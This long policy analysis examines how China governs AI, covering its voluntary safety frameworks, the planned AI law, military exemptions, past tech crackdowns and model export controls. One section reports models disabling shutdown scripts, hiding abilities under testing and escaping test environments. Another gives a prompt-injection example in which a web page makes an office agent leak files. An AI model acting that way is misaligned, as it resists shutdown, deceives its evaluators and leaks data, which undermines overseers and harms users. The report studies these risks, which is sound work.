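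The Chinese commitments set no level of capability at which a company must stop. Zhipu had earlier made a stronger promise at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, where it joined companies such as OpenAI and Google in pledging not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. No regulator can enforce that promise either.

### The planned AI law

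China has no general AI law. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft, but the 2025 plan replaced it with a vaguer reference to legislation for AI's "healthy development". Concordia AI took this to mean that Beijing was in no rush to pass one.

Officials sounded keener on broader AI legislation in 2026. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was accelerating its research on such legislation. On 3 November the NDRC announced that China would speed up the legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These standards could apply to models still in the laboratory, which would be a larger change than another rule for chatbots, but that depends on wording the government has yet to settle.

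At a news conference the same day, NDRC officials promised to deepen the "AI Plus" programme and spread AI through more industries. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports that they cited more than 10,000 advanced smart factories and planned more pilot bases for AI in manufacturing, energy, transport and healthcare. The planners announced faster legislation and faster adoption together, and may see the two as compatible, since companies often want clear rules before they buy a new technology. A law written for that purpose would deal with liability, data and product quality, and might contain little about how capable a model may become.

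The NDRC can't pass the law itself. The State Council normally submits a draft to the legislature's standing committee, which usually reads a bill three times. So far, scholars have written the drafts that have attracted attention, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* was still covering expert drafts in October 2026. One of these, a 2023 model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would have required a permit to develop or provide any AI on a "negative list" of high-risk types, so officials could legally have stopped a project before launch. Whether the government's version keeps such a list will be a better sign of its intentions than when the law passes.

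### Loss of control in three frameworks

TC260 has published a safety framework every September since 2024. The frameworks contain China's fullest official account of how AI might escape human control, and their warnings have become more urgent each year.

The first version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) described loss of control as a possibility for the distant future. TC260 could not rule out that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The second version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, after which an AI might seek power, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the CAC's website said this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic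 AI Risk* (2025) observes that TC260 recognises the two main routes to an AI catastrophe, which are loss of control and help with building weapons of mass destruction.

The third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September 2026. In the preface, TC260 says AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It urges vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will outrun human prediction and control. A separate box describes behaviour that developers have already reported. Some models altered or disabled the script meant to shut them down, and some hid their abilities once they recognised a test. Others broke out of a closed environment to improve their scores and intruded into real systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour could make it harder to interrupt a model or to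 trust its safety tests.

In two years, TC260 moved from describing a speculative scenario about self-awareness to listing observed failures that Western safety researchers would recognize. This is fairly good evidence that Chinese technical experts understand the problem, but weaker evidence that the leadership does. A commentator on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* judged that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but that officials had not made up their minds about it. A major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over very advanced AI as only a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*).

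TC260's general principles in version 3.0 state both of the party-state's aims in one sentence. Promoting the innovative development of AI is "the first priority" (第一要务), while preventing and defusing risks is the "starting point and end goal" of governance. The Chinese phrasing lets an official stress either aim. The first version also put innovative development at the head of its principles, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). Development has stayed first even as fear of self-improving AI has grown from one version to the next.

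Under AI supply chain security, TC260's list of risks also includes countries using export controls to cut off chips, software and tools. Few safety researchers elsewhere would recognise this as a safety risk, and it is plainly a complaint about the United States. Listing it as a risk makes China's access to more computing power a matter of AI safety, although a limit on frontier training would probably have to restrict that access.

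Version 3.0 grades risks by where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. A company is supposed to match its precautions to the grade. An agent that controls equipment in many power stations would presumably rank far above one that sorts a small firm's invoices. But two of the three criteria depend on use, so a very capable unreleased model might rank too low for its abilities.

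A nine-page appendix sets out a framework for managing the risks of agents, and the main text identifies four sources of risk. An agent may have more permissions than it needs, or someone may steal its credentials. It may misread what the user wants or have its goal hijacked while it plans. The tools it calls may be compromised, and false information may get into its memory and distort later decisions. For example, an attacker might plant an instruction on a web page that makes an AI office assistant send confidential files to the wrong person. These are real problems for any company that uses agents, and most of them arise with models well below the frontier.

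Version 3.0 does not legally oblige a developer to stop. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise products. In a fuller Chinese text of the interview, published in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer describes "red lines" in the new version for people who download and use open-source models. These red lines are also advice, since no binding rule backs them. TC260 writes of helping to build a system of laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response, and of studying common guidelines for catastrophic risks, which suggests that much of that system does not exist yet.

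A non-binding framework can still have some effect. If a company ignored it and one of the company's AI agents then caused serious damage, an official could cite the ignored advice when setting a penalty under another law. The company would therefore have reason to follow the cheaper recommendations, but much less reason to abandon a valuable model over a risk that no binding rule covers.

### Who does the drafting

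The companies that must follow the rules help write them. The *Basic Safety Requirements* list 41 drafting organisations, 23 of which are companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud, iFlytek and MiniMax. Eight are universities. The other ten are state institutes and research laboratories, such as the national computer emergency centre, which works with the CAC, and the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The first organisation listed is an electronics standards institute under MIIT.

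No PLA unit is listed among the standard's drafters, but some of the PLA's suppliers are. Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua universities, which have won AI contracts from the PLA, took part, as did Beihang, one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence". Their participation doesn't show that the military influenced the text, because many of China's best computer scientists work at these universities, which would be expected to help write a technical standard.

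China relies on companies to help write technical standards, as other governments do, because few officials know how to filter a training set or test a chatbot. Who decides when a company objects matters more, and the state is in a strong position there. No company has a seat in the leadership of a newer AI standards group, which first met in March 2026. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists vice-chairs from the computer emergency centre, CAICT, the police ministry's research institute and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which outside analysts link to the Ministry of State Security.

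Similar groups contributed to the safety frameworks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the acknowledgements of the second version include leading research laboratories, universities, Alibaba, Huawei and the most influential technical organisations close to the government. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 brought in the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a CAC technical centre, and other institutes and companies for the third version. The regulator's own staff were therefore closely involved.

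China also has a newer body that works mainly on frontier risks, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It is a network of existing institutions that represents China in discussions with foreign safety institutes, and it has no power to license or stop a model. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, consider CnAISDA's emergence pivotal for China's governance of frontier AI but expect it to face substantial obstacles at home.

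The people who know most about loss of control work in laboratories, universities and CnAISDA, and the frameworks they write are voluntary. The CAC can keep a product off the market, but its tests come from a long tradition of policing speech. Zhou Bowen's group may help to combine this expertise with regulatory authority. At its first meeting, Zhou called for standards that anticipate frontier risks and ways for countries to recognise each other's test results.

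### Does promotion soften the rules?

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who studies Chinese regulation of technology companies, thinks outsiders mistake the number of Chinese AI rules for strictness. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she argues that the 2023 measures and various local laws offer the Chinese public little protection. In her view, they serve mainly as a signal to companies, investors and courts that Beijing wants the industry to grow. This may give Chinese companies a temporary advantage, but it leaves regulatory gaps that could lead to accidents or even disasters.

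The history of the 2023 measures supports her. The CAC published the first draft on its own that April. It covered the development of AI products for the public as well as the services themselves, required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, and set fines of up to 100,000 yuan. Three months later, the final version required only "effective measures" to improve the data, contained no fines of its own, and exempted research that stays out of public use. It also had new signatories, including the NDRC and MIIT, which both promote the industry.

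The draft was partly unworkable, however, because no company can guarantee the accuracy of billions of web pages. A regulator that learns this from companies and corrects its text hasn't necessarily given in to them. The research exemption is harder to explain this way, because officials could have kept some duty to report or test powerful models in development and chose not to.

Promoting the industry also affects how officials carry out the rules. Some local governments pay companies a bonus for completing a filing, which turns a safety check into a target for industrial policy. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) describes safety as a "core" to embed in the "flywheel" of development, so that the industry can grow well and sustainably. An institute that thinks of safety this way will probably find it easier to identify precautions that help sales than to recommend that a company not build something.

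The main reply to Zhang is that the party-state imposed the content rules even though they delay launches, force companies to discard data and make chatbots worse at some tasks. The CAC introduced them in 2023, when Chinese companies were anxious to catch up with ChatGPT and a lenient regulator would have waived them. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that, three years later, people in Chinese AI companies are still mainly concerned with practical matters such as filing and content compliance. It also reports that many Chinese experts think their country has a fairly complete system of rules while the United States lacks even a basic federal one.

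A milder reply is that caution about new rules can be sensible. Caixin Global's *As AI Risks Rise, China and US Search for Different Guardrails* (2026) argues that governments can't wait for a disaster, but would hold back useful work if they treated every uncertainty as an immediate threat. On this view, yearly frameworks and recommended standards let China adjust faster than a statute would. The argument is reasonable for hallucinations or biased hiring software, where officials can learn from mistakes. It is much weaker for loss of control over AI, because the first serious mistake might be very hard to correct.

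The content rules show that Beijing is willing to burden its AI companies to protect the Party's control over what people read, which the Party values highly. The state benefits from these rules, while companies such as Baidu and DeepSeek bear the burden. A limit on frontier capability would also require the state to give up growth, influence abroad and perhaps better tools for its police and army, so the content rules are weak evidence that Beijing would accept one. In the earlier model, they raise the estimated likelihood that firms will comply but leave the estimated likelihood that the leaders mean it roughly unchanged.

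The rules have also given China an institution it could use for more than censorship. The CAC already makes hundreds of companies submit their models before launch, and TC260 could add tests for cyberattack skills or resistance to shutdown without waiting for the AI law. China would need testers who can assess such abilities and a pass mark far stricter than 90 percent.

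## What the safety rules leave out: military systems and unreleased models

A Chinese company that never offers its model to the public does not have to submit it to the CAC. Under Article 2, the 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to anyone who uses the technology to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in China. The measures exempt companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering such a service.

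The exemption depends on who uses a model, not on how capable it is. A simple chatbot offered to the public must go through the filing procedure. A far more capable model is exempt if only the company's own programmers use it, or if a state laboratory or PLA unit runs it on a closed network. A company could also skip the filing for a model that it offers only to customers abroad. Article 2 doesn't name the army, but a model on a military network is exempt because the officers using it are not "the public".

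The CAC probably did not write the exemption for the army's benefit. Its April 2023 draft covered anyone who developed or used generative AI products to serve the public in China, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun's side-by-side comparison of the draft and final text. Even that stricter draft would probably not have covered a purely military model. *平衡与发展* (2023), Han Kun's commentary on the final text, explains that regulators added the exemption after public comments. It eased the burden on developers and reassured companies that wanted to use AI in their own offices. The PLA still benefits, since a supplier can develop a model for it without showing the CAC anything.

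### Do later rules narrow the gap?

Most of China's other AI rules also apply only to services. Han Kun's survey *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) covers the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2023 rules on deep synthesis (AI-generated or AI-altered media), both of which apply to internet information services. The deep-synthesis rules also bind companies that supply the technology to someone else's service, so a model developer can't avoid them by letting another firm run the app. The CAC's December 2025 draft rules for AI companions are also limited to services for "the public within the People's Republic of China", according to the legal publisher Chambers.

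The amended Cybersecurity Law sets no test for any model, including military and unreleased ones. TC260's third safety framework goes further by including guidelines for model research and development, but the guidelines are advisory and the framework has no chapter on military use.

The ethics-review measures that MIIT and nine other agencies issued in April 2026 narrow the gap most, because they cover research and development as well as finished products. They apply to AI projects that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* gives a full translation.

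Before starting such a project, its leader must apply to the organisation's ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if there is no suitable committee. The application describes the algorithms, data sources, testing methods and expected uses, and includes a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members must attend an ordinary review meeting. The committee considers, among other things, whether users can control the system and intervene in its operation, and normally has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or reject it. It must generally review an approved project again within 12 months and can suspend or end it.

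This duty applies to unreleased models, even before anyone knows whether they will become products. But the company sets up the committee that judges its project. The measures require the committee to work independently, though its members may find it hard to stop a training run on which their employer has already spent a great deal.

Some projects also need a second review by experts the authorities choose. MIIT's list of these projects includes human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour or health, models that can sway public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks. A frontier language model could well count as able to sway opinion. The list does not include skill at cyberattacks or pathogen design, or set a computing threshold above which every model needs the second review.

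CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of an earlier draft, summarises the committees' job as confirming that a technology neither endangers lives nor undermines the Party-led social order. A committee could therefore follow the rules carefully and still focus mostly on politics, much as the CAC's filing tests do.

The system is also new. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the government began in May with a pilot in the provinces that have national AI innovation zones. Its examples of the risks were algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence, which matter to the public but have little to do with what an unreleased frontier model might do.

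### The army in China's draft AI law

The planned AI law could cover more of the development process than current rules do. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a detailed proposal by legal scholars, would regulate the development of AI as well as its use. Foundation models above a certain level of computing power, size and use would count as "critical AI". Their developers would have to assess the risks at least once a year and report to the regulators, who could inspect premises and copy records. Developers of general-purpose AI would also have to use value alignment (training a model to act in line with human values) and report the results of regular safety assessments.

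The proposal would cover many models that now fall outside the filing procedure, but it also has large exemptions. It would not apply to scientific research or to free and open-source AI. A company might describe a large training run as research, and the open-source exemption could cover many of the models that PLA units already download. The scholars wrote that military development and use "shall be separately regulated by the Central Military Commission".

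Chinese laws commonly leave military matters to the Central Military Commission (CMC). The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 leaves it the protection of military networks, and the Data Security Law of 2021 does the same for military data. The official AI law will very likely contain a similar clause. The PLA would still have rules to follow, but the CMC would write them, and they could in principle be stricter than the civilian ones. By contrast, the scholars' proposal would bind civilian state bodies, including the police, although a body that broke the law might answer only to its own superiors.

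### What is public about the PLA's own rules

Under general PLA testing regulations that took effect in February 2022, new equipment goes through performance tests and operational trials before the PLA formally adopts it, and units assess it again in service. This sequence suits a drone or a radar better than a language model, which may behave differently after each update and can fail on a question that no tester thought of. It is also unclear whether a small software purchase would go through the whole sequence, since the short deadlines in many PLA requests leave little time for long trials.

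The army also has a part in research ethics, since the CMC's Science and Technology Commission was one of ten bodies that issued general measures for ethics review in science and technology in September 2023. These measures require organisations that do AI research in ethically sensitive areas to set up a review committee. Under Article 3, organisations must handle matters of national security and state secrets in accordance with the relevant laws and regulations, which it does not name. A military laboratory may therefore have an ethics committee whose work outsiders never see. The 2026 measures for AI do not mention the military and define the responsible national authorities as State Council departments.

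PLA authors and other Chinese defence experts have written quite openly about unreliable AI. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found concerns about poor data, inadequate testing and systems that commanders could not trust. Chinese officials also maintain that humans must stay in command. Defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said so in March 2026, and China said the same about weapons in its 2025 submission to the United Nations.

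Human command is hardest to achieve with the decision-support software that the PLA wants for its weaker officers. The rule relies on those officers to notice when the software is wrong, but an officer who needs a program to plan an operation may not be able to judge the plan it produces.

None of these public sources gives a permitted error rate for target-recognition models or identifies which officer can take a faulty one out of service. The PLA may well have such rules in classified or internal regulations, since it would lose soldiers and equipment if a system failed in battle. But testing for reliability is different from restraint, because a tool that broke into power grids every time it was used would pass a reliability test.

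Other countries also leave these questions open. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) write that countries are fielding military AI without binding standards for how they design, validate or deploy it. They warn that a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe may do badly in the tropics, and that its users may not notice. In their view, existing certification procedures are still designed for conventional machines.

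### One model in two versions

One example of how the Chinese rules work together is a hypothetical company that trains a large language model in its own data centre, files a public version with the CAC and sells an altered version to a PLA cyber unit. Such a customer is plausible, since Probasco and colleagues found a PLA request for a system that would use "large foundation models" to work with video, images, speech, text and code.

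| Step | Who sees the model | Safety duty |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains it | Its ethics committee, and outside experts if the project is on MIIT's list | Ethics review, if the project poses the risks that the measures name |
| Its own staff use it | The same committee, at a later review | Follow-up review; no CAC filing |
| It releases a filtered version to the public | The CAC's provincial office, then the national CAC | Content tests, filing, labelling |
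| It alters a copy for the PLA unit | The unit, and the authorities that grant any licence or clearance it needs | Contract and secrecy terms; no CAC filing; ethics review uncertain |
| The unit runs the copy on a closed network | The unit and its superiors, up to the CMC | The PLA's own rules |

The CAC tests only the public version of a model. For a cyber unit, a company might train a military copy to stop refusing requests for help with attacks, then train it on military documents. A foreign government would learn nothing about that copy from knowing that the public version had passed the CAC's tests. MIIT is the civilian ministry most likely to know something about both versions, since it leads the ethics-review system and oversees SASTIND, the agency that licenses weapons makers, but the ethics measures do not require it to compare them.

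Suppose the CAC refuses to approve the public version because the model is too good at cyberattacks. This restraint would protect the public from criminals who might have misused the model. But the company could still use the model in-house and sell the altered copy, and it might try harder to win military customers after losing its consumer market. Beijing could truthfully say it had kept a dangerous model off the market, even though the PLA was using it.

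A ban on the training run would leave the company with no model to alter, so it would restrain the PLA to the extent that the PLA depends on commercial developers. To get around the ban, the PLA would need a military or state laboratory that could carry out a run of the same size, and the civilian rules would do little to stop one. A Chinese promise about frontier training would restrain the state only if it covered those laboratories by name.

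### The same exclusion in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act has a similar military exclusion. The European Commission's 2021 proposal left out AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) proposed an amendment to clarify how far the exclusion reached. The final Act, adopted in 2024, instead extended the exclusion to defence and national security, whoever carries out the work. It also exempts systems and models built solely for scientific research.

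In Europe, the hypothetical company would have one duty that it does not have in China. It would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will take more than 10^25 computing operations to train, which may be before the model is finished. The army's copy would fall outside the EU AI Act if the army used it only for defence, but the Act would apply if the police later used the same copy.

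The United States has no general federal law on AI safety from which it could exempt the military. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activities of the federal government.

The Pentagon has a published rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires that these weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use, though the department can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive does not cover every military use of a language model. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and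 Microsoft, to put frontier AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). That phrase sets few limits beyond existing law, and the Pentagon will usually be the first to interpret it.

China's exclusion is therefore fairly ordinary as law, but China differs in who could object to how its army uses the exclusion. The European Commission supervises the largest models and has no army of its own to equip, and the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. In the United States, the president oversees both the Pentagon and the civilian agencies, so the separation between regulator and military is weaker. But Congress, the courts and journalists can compare the Pentagon's conduct with a published directive.

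If the CAC learned of a dangerous military model, it could only raise the matter with Xi, who also commands the army, and no one would have to tell the public or foreign governments what he decided. Companies' duties to help the military also extend to work that their duties to the CAC don't cover. An April 2026 draft revision of the National Defence Mobilisation Law would keep organisations' duty to prepare for mobilisation in peacetime and add a system of data services to support it.

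The gap could also be easier to close in China because one leadership controls both sides. The EU could not extend its AI Act to Europe's armies without the consent of national governments, which wanted the exclusion. Xi could order the CMC to adopt civilian safety tests, and he would not need a legislature's approval. If PLA units then had to require these tests of their suppliers, some of the units' public requests for bids would probably include the requirement.

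## When the state has held technology firms back and when it has not

China's party-state has repeatedly forced large technology companies to give up profitable business, sometimes within days. These cases are the main evidence that it could restrain AI companies too. They are weaker evidence that it would choose to, because a government can easily be strict with a business it doesn't need. The state's own sacrifices therefore matter as much as the companies' losses.

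### Ant Group, Alibaba and Didi

Ant Group, the payments and lending company that Jack Ma built out of Alibaba, planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. It expected to raise about $34 billion, more than any company had before. On 24 October Ma told a conference that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality and that regulators were stifling innovation. On 2 November financial regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives. The same day, officials published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30 percent of the loans they made jointly with banks. Ant funded about 2 percent of the loans it arranged. On 3 November the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing there, Ant suspended the Hong Kong listing, and investors got their money back.

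Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and regulators fined the company about 7.1 billion yuan ($1 billion) that July. A share buyback the same month valued Ant at roughly $79 billion, a quarter of its value at the planned listing. Regulators had good reason to worry about a lender that left banks with nearly all the risk. But they had let the listing proceed until Ma's speech, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Xi personally decided to stop it. The state bore a little of the loss because the national pension fund was one of Ant's shareholders.

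Regulators then acted against other platform companies. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for pressing merchants to sell only on its sites, and Alibaba accepted the penalty. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the CAC suggested that the ride-hailing company Didi delay its New York listing, but Didi went ahead on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. Two days later the CAC opened a security review, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022 and was fined about 8 billion yuan the next month.

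Chinese technology firms do not always obey the state instantly. Didi's managers, for example, ignored a hint and complied only after the CAC gave an order. Officials steer much of the AI industry through informal guidance, so a limit on frontier training would probably have to be explicit to be effective.

The crackdown hurt growth, jobs and investors' goodwill toward the state. Alibaba's shares lost about 80 percent of their value between October 2020 and October 2022, though pandemic lockdowns and new competitors also hurt the company. The crackdown did no obvious harm to the PLA. Some officials hoped that money and engineers would move from shopping apps into chips and other "hard technology". If that happened, the crackdown served the state's strategic aims.

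### Games, bitcoin and gene editing

On 30 August 2021 the National Press and Publication Administration barred under-18s from playing online games except from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Companies had two days to comply. Tencent reported that minors' share of the time spent on its games in China fell from 6.4 percent in September 2020 to 0.7 percent a year later. Tencent lost little revenue, since minors had accounted for less than 5 percent of its Chinese game revenue. A freeze on approvals for new games from July 2021 to April 2022 did more damage to the industry.

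Tencent's figures count only players it had identified as minors, so they would miss a child using a grandparent's account. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle et al., 2023) studied billions of hours of play around an earlier, looser limit from 2019 and found no fall in heavy gaming, though its data did not separate children from adults. A company can fully comply with an order without producing the result officials wanted, and a foreign government watching an AI limit would be similarly unsure whether compliance had produced the intended result.

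Bitcoin mining, in which computers compete to record transactions and earn new coins, is a better comparison for AI because it also requires many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. A State Council committee called for a crackdown on 21 May 2021. Provinces acted within weeks. On 18 June, for example, Sichuan gave power companies two days to cut off 26 suspected mines. Some miners shipped their machines to Kazakhstan or the United States, and others sold them. In September the NDRC and other agencies banned new mining projects nationwide.

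The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had 46 percent of the world's bitcoin computing power in April 2021, before the crackdown, and none that July and August. Its estimate rose to 22 percent in September and was 21 percent in January 2022. A recovery that sudden is hard to believe. Cambridge's researchers thought that many miners had never stopped and had been using foreign internet addresses to hide their location, which would mean that the estimate of zero was wrong. In November 2025 Reuters reported that mining in China was growing again and had reached about 14 percent of the world total by one estimate, partly because some inland regions had cheap surplus power and too many data centres.

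The state gave up little by banning bitcoin mining. Some local governments lost income from electricity, but national leaders saw bitcoin as a waste of power and a way to move money out of the country, and they were promoting their own digital currency. Even so, some miners did not comply. Small mines are much easier to hide than a frontier training run, which needs thousands of scarce chips at one or a few sites. A limit that also covered modest clusters would involve many more operators, as well as local officials who want their data centres used, and some would probably evade it, as some miners did. The obedience figure of 0.9 in the earlier model therefore seems reasonable for a few large AI companies but too high for everyone else.

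The gene-editing case began with a scientist rather than a large company. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. The government ordered him to stop within days. His university dismissed him in January 2019, and that December a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for illegal medical practice. Two colleagues received lighter sentences.

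Chinese guidelines from 2003 barred implanting edited embryos, but they carried no criminal penalty. Since March 2021 it has been a crime, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. In 2024 the science ministry's ethical guidelines repeated the ban on clinical use of edited eggs, sperm and embryos. China kept funding gene therapy and laboratory research on embryos.

Among the older cases, the gene-editing case comes closest to safety restraint, because officials closed off a technology in which a Chinese scientist had been first. But they acted after worldwide condemnation, and gene-edited babies offered the state no clear economic or military return. A biosecurity law that took effect in April 2021 left the army's own activities to the Central Military Commission, as other Chinese laws do. The authorities also acted only after the twins were born, which makes the case a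 poor precedent for a frontier model whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

### How the pressure eased

By the spring of 2022 the economy was weak, and the leadership changed its tone towards platform companies. In April the Politburo promised to support their "healthy development". That July nearly 20 percent of young people in the urban workforce were unemployed. In January 2023 a senior central bank official said the clean-up of 14 platform companies' financial businesses was basically complete. In February 2025 Xi met Ma and other founders, including DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, and urged them to show their talents.

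As the mood changed, regulators also weakened or dropped new rules. The CAC's April 2023 draft rules on generative AI included fines and covered unreleased research, but both provisions were gone within three months. In December 2023 the games regulator proposed limits on how companies encourage players to spend, and a sell-off by investors helped defeat the proposal in about a month. Tencent's shares fell 12 percent in a day and NetEase's about 25 percent. Within two weeks Reuters reported that the official in charge of games had lost his post, and in January the draft disappeared from the regulator's website.

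Angela Huyue Zhang describes this pattern in her book *High Wire* (2024). Chinese regulators tend to leave an industry alone for years, because nobody wants to act before the leadership does. They then compete to be strict once the leadership signals displeasure, and ease off when the economic damage becomes clear. If she is right, getting companies to obey a limit on frontier AI would be less of a problem than keeping it in place. The platform crackdown lasted about two years. An AI limit would have to last through a recession, a change in the leadership's priorities and a rival's breakthrough, and companies that expected it to be lifted might comply while keeping their chips and staff ready.

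### Chips and companies that Beijing wanted to keep

Officials have also put AI companies at a disadvantage. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips, but told their suppliers to stop work after the CAC's order.

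This is stronger evidence than the Ant case or the game limits, because the state accepted slower progress in a technology it values. But the purpose was to create demand for Chinese chips, which officials reportedly thought were already about as good as the Nvidia chips China could still legally buy. Beijing gave up some AI capability in the short term to gain more independence later. A limit on frontier AI would bring no comparable benefit unless China's leaders valued safety itself or got something in return from other countries.

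The NDRC intervened more directly in April 2026, when it ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, adds that the authorities investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had breached export law. The state stood to keep the technology by denying Meta and the founders their deal.

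### The talks on overseas access

In June and early July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) on restricting foreigners' access to China's best models, including unreleased ones. The NDRC also took part. According to The Straits Times, officials discussed limits on both closed and open models, making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and controlling who may fund AI start-ups. Two of the sources said any restrictions might cover only future models.

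The companies kept releasing models in the meantime. Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July, a day early (Cheung and Wang 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). Zhipu, which had been at the meetings, published the weights of its new model a month later.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the export catalogue that had earlier given Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. From that day, companies planning to export one of them had to register, and the public had until 15 November to comment. In *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, Stan (2026) reports the thresholds for large models given by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. They are more than 10^26 computing operations in training, more than 2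 trillion parameters, or a place among the ten most capable models in the world.

The draft treats the various ways of reaching foreign users very differently:

| How the technology reaches foreigners | Treatment in the October draft |
|---|---|
| Remote use through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other software) | Outside the controls |
| Open-source release of a restricted technology | Nearly automatic licence |
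| Restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Restricted model installed locally abroad in other cases | Export licence |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| AI-driven generation of malicious code; models trained on "core data"; agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Export banned |

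The immediate effect on companies was small. By 22 October, six days after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release models openly and license them overseas. Yuyuan Tantian assured the industry that AI companies "can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual". The talks led to a register and a proposed licensing system, and foreigners kept their access to Chinese models.

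Officials gave safety as one of their reasons. According to Xinhua, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said that terrorists or other hostile groups could use malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control. Two of the sources for the July report also said that the authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, Anthropic's model for cybersecurity work, at least partly because they feared Washington would use it against China. That fear is as much a reason to build a Chinese equivalent as to restrain one.

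Most of the design fits protecting an asset better than controlling a danger. Trade and planning officials ran the talks, and the listed options dealt with theft and foreign money. A world top-ten ranking measures competitive value, since a model drops out when ten better ones appear, no matter how dangerous it still is. In its answers on ifeng, the ministry also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, and said it had consulted the main companies beforehand.

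Publishing a model's weights is the least safe way to release it, because nobody can recall them. Yet under the draft, a company could get a licence to do this almost automatically, while a company installing a closed model for a single foreign customer would face stricter requirements. The ban on malicious-code technology could correct this if officials applied it to general models that can write attacks. If they applied it only to specialised hacking tools, it would not cover a model such as Zhipu's.

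The controls would also leave the PLA free to use any model that a company may not export.

The United States acted on the same mix of motives in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Washington lifted the controls on Fable after the company added safeguards. Chinese firms are not alone in quickly obeying government orders about AI, and the American order was far more disruptive than anything Beijing has publicly imposed on its own frontier developers.

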